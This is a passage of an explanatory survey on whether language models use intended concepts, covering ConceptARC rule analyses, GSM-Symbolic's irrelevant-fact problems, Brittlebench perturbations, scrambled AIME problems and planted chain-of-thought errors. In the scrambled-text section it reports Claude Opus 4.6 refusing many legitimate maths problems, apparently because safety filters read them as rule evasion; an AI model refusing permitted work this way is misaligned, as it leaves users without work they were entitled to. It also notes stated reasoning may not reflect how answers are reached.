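### When the program is right and the answer is wrong

Because the definitions are programs, Beger and colleagues could run them and compare the results with the same model's other answers. When a program was correct, meaning that it worked on the puzzle's own examples and test grid, its result matched the model's other answer 99.1% of the time if that answer was right, but only 21.1% of the time if it was wrong. They conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly.

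The low figure follows almost entirely from the choice of cases. A program that follows the right rule must disagree with a wrong answer, so perfect programs would have produced 0% agreement. The 21.1% comes from programs that passed the puzzle's few examples but departed from the intended rule on some other grid. In those cases, the model's answer at least matched its own program's output. This was common in inversion, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's program agreed with 73% of its wrong answers. Some of these answers may reflect reasonable readings of an ambiguous puzzle.

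A better measure is how often models made errors after writing a correct program. Across all five models combined, the error rate was about 7% for single classifications, 16% for generation and 10% for inversion. On P-ARC the rates were about 19%, 40% and 30%, from far fewer cases. The models did fail to use rules they had written correctly, but these error rates are less dramatic than the drop in the combined score.

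These failures may still be errors in carrying out the rule. A computer runs a program without making mistakes, whereas in the other tests the model has to apply the rule itself, cell by cell. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct general program for 64.5% of the puzzles but produced the one required output grid for 63.4%, which suggests that finding the rule wasn't always the hard part. Researchers could check by giving a model its own correct program and asking it to redo the items it got wrong. If it still failed, the problem would be in carrying out the rule. If it succeeded, it probably hadn't been using that rule the first time.

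## Do correct answers rest on the intended concept?

A model can also get an answer right without using the concept behind the question, as the skin-lesion network did when it relied on rulers in the images. In tasks that test abstract concepts, such cues are seldom as easy to spot and change. ARC puzzles help because solving each one requires finding a rule, so researchers can ask for the rule and compare it with the one the designer intended.

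### How ARC and ConceptARC work

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, in which each cell has one of ten colours. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one puzzle, the rule is roughly to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and produce the complete result. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

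Chollet meant the ARC puzzles to need only knowledge that people are born with or learn very early, such as the idea that the world contains objects, a sense of which of two groups is larger, and basic notions of shape and containment. The puzzles use no language. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asks whether leaving out language to be fair to people makes the test unfair to language models, which lack people's evolved advantage in vision. This is a good reason not to treat ARC as a test of abstraction in general, since trouble with coloured shapes may be weak evidence about a model's grasp of a concept like haiku.

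One correct grid is also weak evidence that a solver has grasped the concept. A puzzle may require counting shapes, but a solver might get the same answer by picking the colour that covers the most cells. To make such luck less likely, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, wrote ten easy puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "copy". Each puzzle has three test grids, 480 in all. In one puzzle on "same and different", the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, the grid is divided in two, and the correct answer is both halves if they match but only the left one if they don't. A shortcut that works for one of these puzzles probably won't work for the others.

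With three tries per grid, people solved between 83% and 97% of the grids, depending on the concept. GPT-4 solved between 3% and 33%. Many of the people's mistakes were near misses. For example, one person asked to copy an object into a rectangle put the copy in the right place but deleted the original, so counting correct grids understates how often people understood the concept. Moskvichev and colleagues also admit that a few of their puzzles are ambiguous or allow shortcuts, such as returning the input unchanged.

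### Correct grids and the rules behind them

By 2025, reasoning models had overtaken people on the original ARC puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised October 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues used ConceptARC to test whether the models were using the intended concepts. They gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 every puzzle once as an image and once as text, with a digit for each colour. Each model had one attempt per test grid to give the output and state the rule in words.

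o3 got 77.1% of the grids right when it received the puzzles as text. People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% right on their first try. Gemini scored 66.0% on text and Claude 60.2%, though Claude would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted answers in the wrong format, such as those with brackets around the rows. When o3 received the puzzles as images, its score fell to 5.6%. Letting it write and run Python code raised that to 29.2%, probably because o3 could then use image-processing software.

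The researchers then hand-sorted the rules that all three models stated in the runs where they could use Python. A correct-intended rule fits the examples and uses the concept the designers had in mind. A correct-unintended rule fits the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. The table gives the results in percent. The three middle columns show which kind of rule came with the correct grids. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows how often a model stated the intended rule across all 480 test grids, whether or not its grid was correct.

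| Solver and format | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Intended rule, all grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 57.5 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 23.5 |
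| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 14.4 |
| People, images | 73 | 91.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 | unknown |

On text, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. For people the figure was 9%, leaving out rules that were too unclear to classify. (Beger and colleagues give it as 7%, because they keep the unclear rules in the total.)

In one puzzle, people saw that the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini ignored position and sorted the shapes by size and by the digits that stood for their colours, and its output was wrong. Recolouring the shapes could change Gemini's order, but it wouldn't change which shapes were at the top and bottom. Gemini's rule therefore depended on the digits, which shouldn't matter and which people looking at the picture couldn't see.

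The figure for people is less certain than it looks. About 19% of their correct grids came with an unclear or missing rule. If all of those grids had rested on unintended rules, the share of people's correct grids that did so would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the original study had also excluded 55 of its 482 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations, while no model was excluded for poor explanations. The researchers also had no rules from people whose grids were wrong.

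On text, o3 beat Claude by more than 20 points in accuracy, but the two models stated the intended rule almost equally often, for 275 and 276 grids. About half of o3's lead came from unintended rules that happened to give the right grid, and the other half came from making fewer mistakes after stating the intended rule. So accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the concept, by 18 and 14 points, but was about right for Claude.

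These labels involve judgement. When four members of the team independently labelled the same 192 rules, each pair agreed about 85% of the time on average. The models' rules also varied between runs. Over three runs on 48 of the test grids, each model's rule got the same label every time in only about 55% of cases. The totals hardly changed, though, and o3 and Claude again stated the intended rule about equally often (60% and 59%). A model that uses the concept on one attempt and an odd pattern of digits on the next has some grasp of the concept, but not a robust one. For 454 of the 480 grids, at least one of the three models stated the intended rule in at least one of its runs on text.

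### Is an unintended rule a failure?

As in the potemkin test on ARC, an unintended rule may fit the examples as well as the intended one, so it may seem unfair to mark down a solver for finding it. Some unintended rules are also quite good. In a puzzle on "inside and outside", Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers count this as a substitute for the concept of containment, but a programmer might well define "outside" similarly, as the region from which one can reach the edge without crossing the shape. The rule fails only in unusual cases. For example, if a solid three-by-three magenta block lay outside the shape, its middle cell wouldn't touch any black, so the rule would leave it magenta.

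Other unintended rules are plainly shortcuts. Asked to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. A covered shape shows fewer of its cells, so this worked for the examples and the puzzle's other test grids. It would fail if the bottom shape were solid and mostly visible and the top one were full of holes. In a puzzle on "above and below", o3's rule relied on the colour with the largest digit, which in both examples happened to be the colour of the misplaced cells.

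Whether a rule resembles a human one matters less than whether it works on new cases, which the study's figures let us check. Given the puzzles as text, o3 produced a correct grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. The figures for Gemini are 95% and 54%. Some of this difference may arise because hard puzzles lead to both unintended rules and slips. Still, the unintended rules failed on the next grid nearly half the time, so most of them were probably not just the intended concept in different words.

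Beger and colleagues also tested directly whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits by replacing them with symbols such as "!" and "?". On the public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, its accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The researchers think that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. That is plausible, but the symbols may also be harder for a model to process for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The model also kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1.

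Nobody has tested people on the digits instead of the picture, and the researchers acknowledge that people might use the same shortcuts. They reply that others have taken high scores on this digit format as proof of humanlike abstraction, and that the scores don't prove it. This is a fair reply to those claims, but it leaves open how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

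Some people at AI companies find this question less interesting than the results. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that talking about what models can do was more productive than adding that they can do it only for some particular reason. Mitchell, who worked on both ConceptARC studies, grants in the same article that a system such as AlphaFold is useful although nobody knows exactly how it works, but she is concerned about trust where answers are hard to check. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, but a user who wants a model to apply a concept to thousands of new cases has to rely on the rule the model uses. The reason behind a correct answer therefore matters a great deal for brittleness.

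### Do the stated rules show how models got their answers?

This analysis assumes that the model used the rule it stated. The evidence for this is that the rule correctly described the model's own output grid in more than 90% of cases (98% for o3 on text and 92% for Claude), including cases where the grid was wrong. If the models had made up plausible rules afterwards, their wrong grids would presumably have contradicted those rules more often.

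But a match doesn't prove that the rule produced the grid. A model might reach a grid by some other route and then describe it accurately, as people sometimes do with their own decisions. There is reason to suspect this of reasoning models. Quanta Magazine reports that when Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. That finding is about intermediate steps rather than a final summary, but it shows that the text a model writes may have little to do with how it finds the answer. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell calls stated rules "only a first approximation" to an explanation.

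A stronger check is to apply the model's stated rule to many new grids and see whether the model's answers match the results, including on grids where the stated rule and the intended rule give different results. Beger and colleagues later came close to this in the potemkin test on ARC, where they had models write their rules as programs.

### When poor sight hides the concept

On images, accuracy instead understated the models' grasp of the intended rules. Gemini got about one grid in 17 right but stated the intended rule for almost one in four. Claude stated the rule about twice as often as it got the grid right, and o3 stated it for 40.0% of grids but got only 29.2% right. There were signs of misperception in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. This is a clear case of performance below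 competence, because a model that can say what should happen to a shape doesn't lack the concept when it draws the shape one cell too far to the left.

The effect of Python supports this explanation. o3's accuracy rose fivefold when it could use Python's image-processing software, which helps a program find the edges of the cells but doesn't supply the concept of "inside". Misreading the images probably doesn't explain everything, though, because even with Python, o3 stated the intended rule less often on images than on text. The study can't show whether o3 misread the examples so badly that there was no sensible rule to find, or whether it was worse at finding rules in pictures.

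Tests that require long answers may also underestimate what models understand, even when the puzzles are given as text. "Clean up" puzzles ask the solver to remove stray cells and reproduce the rest of the grid, and o3 got 47% of these right, against 89% for people. On "count", where the answer is often a short row of cells, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. But copying errors can't fully explain the poor results on "clean up", because about half of the models' valid rules for it were unintended. One of o3's rules recoloured each cell to match most of its neighbours, without distinguishing an object from the noise around it.

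### Ten test grids for every rule

With a single test grid, a model can be right by luck. In one puzzle on "horizontal and vertical", only two outputs were plausible, so o3 would be right half the time even with an irrelevant rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) reduces this problem by building puzzles from small programs that each combine a layout, a selector and an action. For example, the layout might contain a hollow rectangle with objects in and around it, the selector might pick out the objects inside, and the action might colour them green. The same action would test "above and below" if the selector picked out the objects above a reference object instead.

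The researchers made ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, with 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. A reviewer found faults in 6.2% of the puzzles, and the team corrected them. An assistant who didn't know the intended concepts named the right one 97% of the time.

They tested eight open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. If it had understood each rule either completely or not at all, both figures would have been about 63%. If its errors had been independent and equally likely everywhere, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of the puzzles. The actual 23.2% falls between these two cases. In 70% of the puzzles, Qwen got some grids right and others wrong,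 which suggests that it often had only part of a rule, or a rule that it couldn't apply reliably.

The researchers take the low figure for ten out of ten as evidence that models don't solve the puzzles robustly. In 69% of the puzzles, at least one of the models solved each of the ten grids, which is some evidence that the grids are solvable. But the researchers didn't measure how often a person would get all ten right, and people make careless mistakes on these puzzles too.

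Qwen did worst on "count" (33%), "same and different" (36%) and "order" (40%), which require comparing or counting things, and best on "center" (83%). But the same model scored 91% on "count" and 96% on "same and different" on the original ConceptARC, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that it lacks the concept of number. The original puzzles usually represent a count as a separate bar, while the new ones use coloured stripes over the input grid, which may be harder to produce. If so, the low "count" score reflects the answer's format as much as the concept.

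Contamination may also explain part of the difference. Qwen scored 86.7% on the whole original set, which has been public since 2023. The researchers judged their new puzzles to be no harder and possibly easier, so they suspect that some models had seen the old ones. That judgement is hard to check without human scores on both sets.

For comparison, the team trained a small network called VARC only on these puzzles. It has about 18 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as Qwen. With three examples per puzzle, VARC solved all ten test grids in only 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, far more often than any of the language models, which had seen three. The comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that many failures came from having too few examples to determine the rule. People who think that models learn inefficiently could reply that ARC requires solving a new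 puzzle from three examples.

The researchers excluded proprietary models so that others could reproduce the results. The leading proprietary models might do much better. In the Qwen family, newer models did much better than the older Qwen3-32B, which scored 10.5% despite being slightly larger than Qwen3.5-27B.

### What the models group together

Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the networks. As a model reads a puzzle, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. The researchers recorded this list at the end of the third example, when the model had seen everything it needed to infer the rule. They then asked which puzzles had similar lists. If puzzles a and b share a label, such as the action "recolour", and puzzle c has a different one, the measure is the probability that

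d(a, b) < d(a, c),

where d is the distance between two lists. A probability of 50% means that the label makes no difference.

In Qwen's early layers, puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. In later layers the action mattered most, with a peak of 73.4%. At the same layer, the figure was 64.5% for the 16 concepts and 57.7% for the selector, the part of the rule that determines which objects to change. So a puzzle about recolouring the objects inside a box tended to be closer to other recolouring puzzles than to other puzzles about insides. To test whether this was only because the grids looked alike, the comparison was limited to puzzles with similar sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells, and the peak fell only slightly, to 71.6%. Measurements of the grids' appearance alone reached 60.0%.

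This gives some support to the view that models form real abstractions. "Recolour" and "move" are abstract categories that cover puzzles with very different layouts and rules, and the network grouped these puzzles together without being given the labels. Critics can reply that these are categories of editing, which a system trained to produce outputs would be expected to learn, and that the network's grouping reflects the relations ConceptARC set out to test much less strongly. The result also fits Mitchell and Krakauer's third possibility, since the network might sort puzzles in a way that is useful but different from people's. Measuring that difference would require asking people to sort the same puzzles freely, which nobody has done.

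The critics' reading has a weakness because distance shows only which features dominate a representation, and others can be present too. Qwen solved 58% of the test grids on "inside and outside", so it must have had some way to tell which objects were inside, whether or not that affected the distances much. The encouraging reading also has a weakness, because a network can group rules sensibly and still be very bad at applying them. The version of VARC that could fully solve only 2% of the puzzles grouped them by action even more strongly than Qwen, at 86.2%.

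The researchers say that they found a correlation, and that the models may not use these groupings when they answer. They suggest testing this by pushing a puzzle's representation towards a different group, say from recolouring to moving, and seeing whether the model then moves the objects.

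## Do answers survive rewording and irrelevant detail?

If a model solves a problem by using the right concept, it should still solve it after a change that has nothing to do with the concept. In the notation of the potemkin study, if two texts x and x′ differ only in irrelevant ways, then f*(x) = f*(x′), so a model that accepts one and rejects the other must be wrong about one of them. This makes a convenient test, because researchers can run it on thousands of questions without knowing what rule a model follows. They have tried four main kinds of change:

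- Names and numbers: the same word problem with other people and other quantities. New numbers change the answer but not the method.
- Wording and layout: a paraphrase, typing errors or extra spaces.
- Irrelevant facts: a detail that makes no difference to the answer.
- Mistakes in the reasoning: the question stays the same, but researchers tamper with a partial solution that the model has to continue.

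### New names and numbers

The best-known study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), came from Apple in October 2024. The researchers started from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of the problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, and added conditions that kept the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each template, giving 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models from 2023 and 2024, most of them small, but also GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview.

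Most of the models did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87% on the original questions to an average of 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o hardly changed (95% and 94.9%). Scores also varied between sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst differed by about 15 points. Changing the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching problems to similar ones in their training data rather than reasoning formally.

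Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, replied that chance could explain much of this. If a model has an 82% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 100) = 0.038,

or 3.8 points. Over 50 sets, the best and worst scores would then typically be about 17 points apart, slightly more than the gap for Phi-3.5-mini.

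The variation still matters, even though that calculation is right. Mirzadeh and colleagues set nearly all the models to output the most probable token every time, so an identical question should get an identical answer. If a model got either every version of a template right or every version wrong, it would have scored the same on all 50 sets. The variation therefore shows that new names and numbers often turned right answers into wrong ones. Ivanova and colleagues think many of these errors were arithmetic slips, which people also make, and don't count them as failures of reasoning.

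The average drops are also uncertain. For 21 of the 25 models, Ivanova and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between scores on the original questions and the new ones. One of the other four did better on the new questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact, and later acknowledged that the drops they reported aren't significant on the critics' assumptions. Still, a test with only 100 original questions could easily miss a real drop of five or six points, and most models scored lower on the new questions.

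Some of the new questions were also harder. In the one template the Apple team printed in full, a total that was 62 in the original problem ranges from 100 to 500, and an answer that was 14 ranges from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with these numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop, but it comes from a single template, and for Llama3-8B the same change made only a 0.8-point difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that two larger models add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

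The Apple team also made the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. The longest version adds a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills, which lowers the cost to $18. With two such clauses added, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 37.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 94.9% to 88.0% for GPT-4o, while o1-preview stayed at about 94%. But these additions change the problem and make it harder for anyone, so they don't test brittleness in the sense used here.

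### Five small kiwis

The most famous result of the Apple study involves irrelevant facts in math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

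When questions included facts like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. These drops are much too large to be sampling error. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra fact before asking the version that had it. This didn't help Llama3-8B, although some weaker models improved a lot. They noticed that models often turned a phrase into an operation regardless of context, such as multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount.

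The main objection is that some of these facts aren't clearly irrelevant. In one problem, someone buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, because giving bread away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, which is a reasonable reading because the word "if" makes the donation sound like part of the question. On another problem, o1-preview clearly made a mistake. The question was what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

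*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests the objection with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions with irrelevant facts, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, 945 of which were usable. The models showed almost the same drop on these as Apple had found. When the researchers kept only the 117 questions whose added facts GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, the models lost between zero and two points, statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

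This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, particularly since it includes GPT-4o, one of the models Apple tested. People usually mention things for a reason, so it is sensible in conversation to try to use every fact. One fact that passed the check was a 15% discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem where the buyer wanted fewer. A model that applied a discount whenever one was mentioned would get this wrong, and the models rarely made mistakes of this kind.

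This check may be unreliable because a language model decided which facts were ambiguous, and the same facts may confuse both it and the models taking the test. The filter would then remove the questions that reveal their shared misunderstanding. One rejected fact was that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season, which most readers would probably ignore in a question about this season. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both judged the questions and often disagreed. Claude kept 36% and GPT-5.5 kept 12%, although the drop disappeared with either judge. With 117 questions, the check could also miss a loss of three or four points. Having people solve the questions would be a better check, because the facts that matter here are those that mislead models but hardly any people.

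### Typing errors, padding and paraphrase

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied a much wider range of harmless changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. They made typing and spacing errors, padded the start and end of questions with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, added context such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. To check that the edited questions still had the same answers, they had GPT-5 examine 2,400 with the riskiest edits, such as typing errors and deleted words. It found only five where the edit had removed or changed something essential, and it usually agreed with human experts who examined a smaller sample.

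The table shows each model's accuracy on the unchanged questions in percent, then how many points it lost to the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Unchanged questions | Typing and spacing errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
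| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typing and spacing errors lowered every model's score, including those of the two leading proprietary models from 2025. The errors were severe, because the standard setting gave each word a 50% chance of containing a typo. People would probably make more mistakes on such text too, but the study has no human scores. The table also shows only the worst change of each kind, which makes models look more fragile than they would under a typical change. For example, Claude lost 6.5 points when extra spaces were added at random within the text, but only 0.2 when they were added around punctuation. Its score rose by 1.5 points with spaces at the start and end of the question, so differences of a point or two may mean little.

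Paraphrasing barely hurt most models' performance, though GPT-5 was the main exception. Romanou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's paraphrases may be easier to understand than the originals, because models tend to write in a standard style. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how models handle the odd ways in which people word their questions.

The researchers also measured how much of a model's inconsistency came from the changes. Let Y be 1 when the model answers a version of a question correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Then

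Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within each question.

Their brittleness score is the average variance within questions divided by the total variance. Suppose a model gets all ten versions of one question right and five of the ten versions of another. The variance between the questions is 0.0625 and the average variance within them is 0.125, so the score is 0.125 ÷ 0.1875, or two-thirds. The actual scores were around one half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the proprietary ones. These are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version once and some answers might have changed on a second try with the same wording. A model that gets nearly everything right can still have a high score, because a few unstable answers can make up most of its variance.

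Writing out its reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss across the most harmful typing and spacing errors, from 2.79 points to 2.38. This fits the idea that the damage occurs when the model reads the question, since careful reasoning about a misread question still leads to a wrong answer.

Scores on one programming test almost collapsed for a reason that had little to do with concepts. When the researchers split words in the instructions, models copied the splits into their code. One model correctly subtracted the whole part of a number but wrote the variable as "numbe r", so the program couldn't run. A person reading the code would still see that the model had understood the task.

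### Problems in scrambled text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (*Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, 2026) went further by using 13 reversible transformations to scramble problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students. Some transformations put "not not" in front of words or swapped terms for their opposites and supplied a key. Others reversed the letters of each word, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text along a winding path through a grid. For every transformation except the double negatives, which need no key, the prompt explained the change and told the model to recover the original problem before solving it.

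GPT-5.4 lost an average of only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Open-weight reasoning models did far worse, with average losses of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for the small Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, which doesn't show how well it can do the mathematics. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

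All the models handled double negatives and swapped terms fairly well, but the open-weight models did worse when the order of words or letters changed. When the text of a 2024 problem ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini solved it 99% of the time and Qwen3-30B 16%. When the same text ran up and down the columns, Gemini's accuracy fell to 65% and Qwen's to about 1%. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from decoding the text, since a column of single letters is awkward input for a model that processes text as tokens.

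The researchers describe the decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they report no human results, and the task would certainly be tedious. They also counted an answer as wrong if it ran past 32,000 tokens, so some models may have run out of space. On one layout, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems.

To remove the decoding, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy on that problem fell for all five open-weight models, which had between 7 billion and 120 billion weights, while the proprietary models held up better. Attention is how a network weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In the models they could examine, 10–16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier problems while the model solved the last one. This doesn't prove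 that the misplaced attention caused the errors, but a model that can solve a problem when it appears alone has the necessary concepts, so failing it after three unrelated problems suggests trouble managing a long text.

### Mistakes planted in the reasoning

Reasoning models also need to recover from errors in their own reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on nine open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They collected over 1,100 problems in mathematics, science and logic that every model had solved. They cut off each chain of thought at five points, tampered with it, and had the same model continue eight times. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

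In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N makes a number that is 12 less than nine times N. So 500 + N = 9N − 12, which gives N = 64. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the correct equation. When they inserted a passage about slavery and the American Civil War, it identified the passage as irrelevant to the problem.

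Most models recovered from damaged reasoning nearly every time, and larger ones generally did better. In one comparison, QwQ-32B was robust on 99.3% of problems and the smallest model on 65.3%. QwQ succeeded 97.1% of the time when it continued the smallest model's damaged reasoning, while the smallest model succeeded 67.1% of the time when it continued QwQ's. Recovery therefore depended mainly on which model continued the reasoning. The smallest model may also be unreliable without tampering, since the test required it to have solved each problem only once beforehand.

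Early disturbances did more harm. Recovery could take a lot of extra text, and QwQ's reasoning became 167% longer on average after an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. Paraphrasing the earlier reasoning caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. The paraphrasing removed phrases such as "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to under 8%, and the reasoning often became much shorter.

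Adding the word "Wait" after a disturbance often helped. On the logic problems, when the researchers had inserted the start of an unrelated train of thought early on, the average share of problems on which models were robust rose by 20.5 percentage points with "Wait". The share without it was therefore at most 79.5%, so recovery wasn't always close to perfect. The result also suggests that models don't recover only by ignoring what they have written, because adding one word would then make no difference.

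Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found much larger losses in small models. They gave 13 models flawed partial solutions to GSM8K problems and asked them to finish, using 100 problems for each kind of flaw. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets three times as many from Shane, and then gives half of the total to Sam. The partial solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27, although it correctly answered 28 when the partial solution had no error. Given a different mistake of the same kind, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and corrected it.

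With wrong arithmetic, Ministral 3B lost 58 points, Gemma 3 4B lost 56 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 35. GPT-5.2 lost 7, Qwen3 235B lost 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none. When the units changed partway through, for instance from minutes to seconds, GPT-5.2 lost another 8 points and Qwen3 235B lost 7. But Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal point out that many of the questions didn't say which unit to use, so an answer of 10,800 seconds might be as correct as one of 180 minutes.

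Irrelevant remarks in the solution, such as someone's favourite number, lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. This is a much smaller drop than in the kiwi result, but the task was easier because the solution still contained the correct steps and sometimes the final answer. A digression in a draft may also be easier to dismiss than a fact in the question, which the person asking presumably had a reason to mention.

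The two studies of planted mistakes are hard to compare directly. Von Recum and colleagues had reasoning models continue their own long chains of reasoning on problems they had already solved. The models in *Fragile Thoughts*, most of which were not built mainly for reasoning, were instructed to complete short solutions written by someone else. A model that continues from the planted figure of 54 buttons may be deferring to the user instead of failing at addition.

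Training for reasoning probably does help, however, though how much depends heavily on the task. In another test by von Recum and colleagues, models had to find the first mistake in other solutions. The models included two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to reason at length and one trained to follow instructions. On a word-sorting task, the reasoning version found the mistake 50.8% of the time and the other version 2.8%. On arithmetic with several steps, the two were almost equal, at 76.4% and 76.0%.

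### What a drop in accuracy shows

Small models remain the most fragile. They lose many points when problems are padded, and they often reach a wrong answer when they have to finish a solution that contains a wrong step. Open-weight reasoning models are much better at correcting their own reasoning, but they can fail completely when the letters of a problem are in a strange order. The leading proprietary models from 2025 and early 2026 handle most of these changes, apart from Claude's refusals. Heavy typing errors still lower their scores by several points when they answer with little thinking, and facts that might be relevant can still mislead them.

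Paraphrase was the least harmful kind of change for six of the eight models in *Brittlebench*, while damaged spelling hurt all eight. A model that depended on familiar wording should do much worse when questions are paraphrased, so these results don't look like a general lack of concepts. Since the models could answer many of the same questions in clean text, they most likely misread the damaged versions. A misread question is still a failure for the user, but correcting the spelling first may fix it.

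Stable answers don't prove that a model has the right concept either. Someone who thinks every discount applies to every purchase will make the same mistake however the question is worded. Questions like the one about the discount on 50 anchors, or tasks that change a familiar convention, can expose a wrong rule like this.

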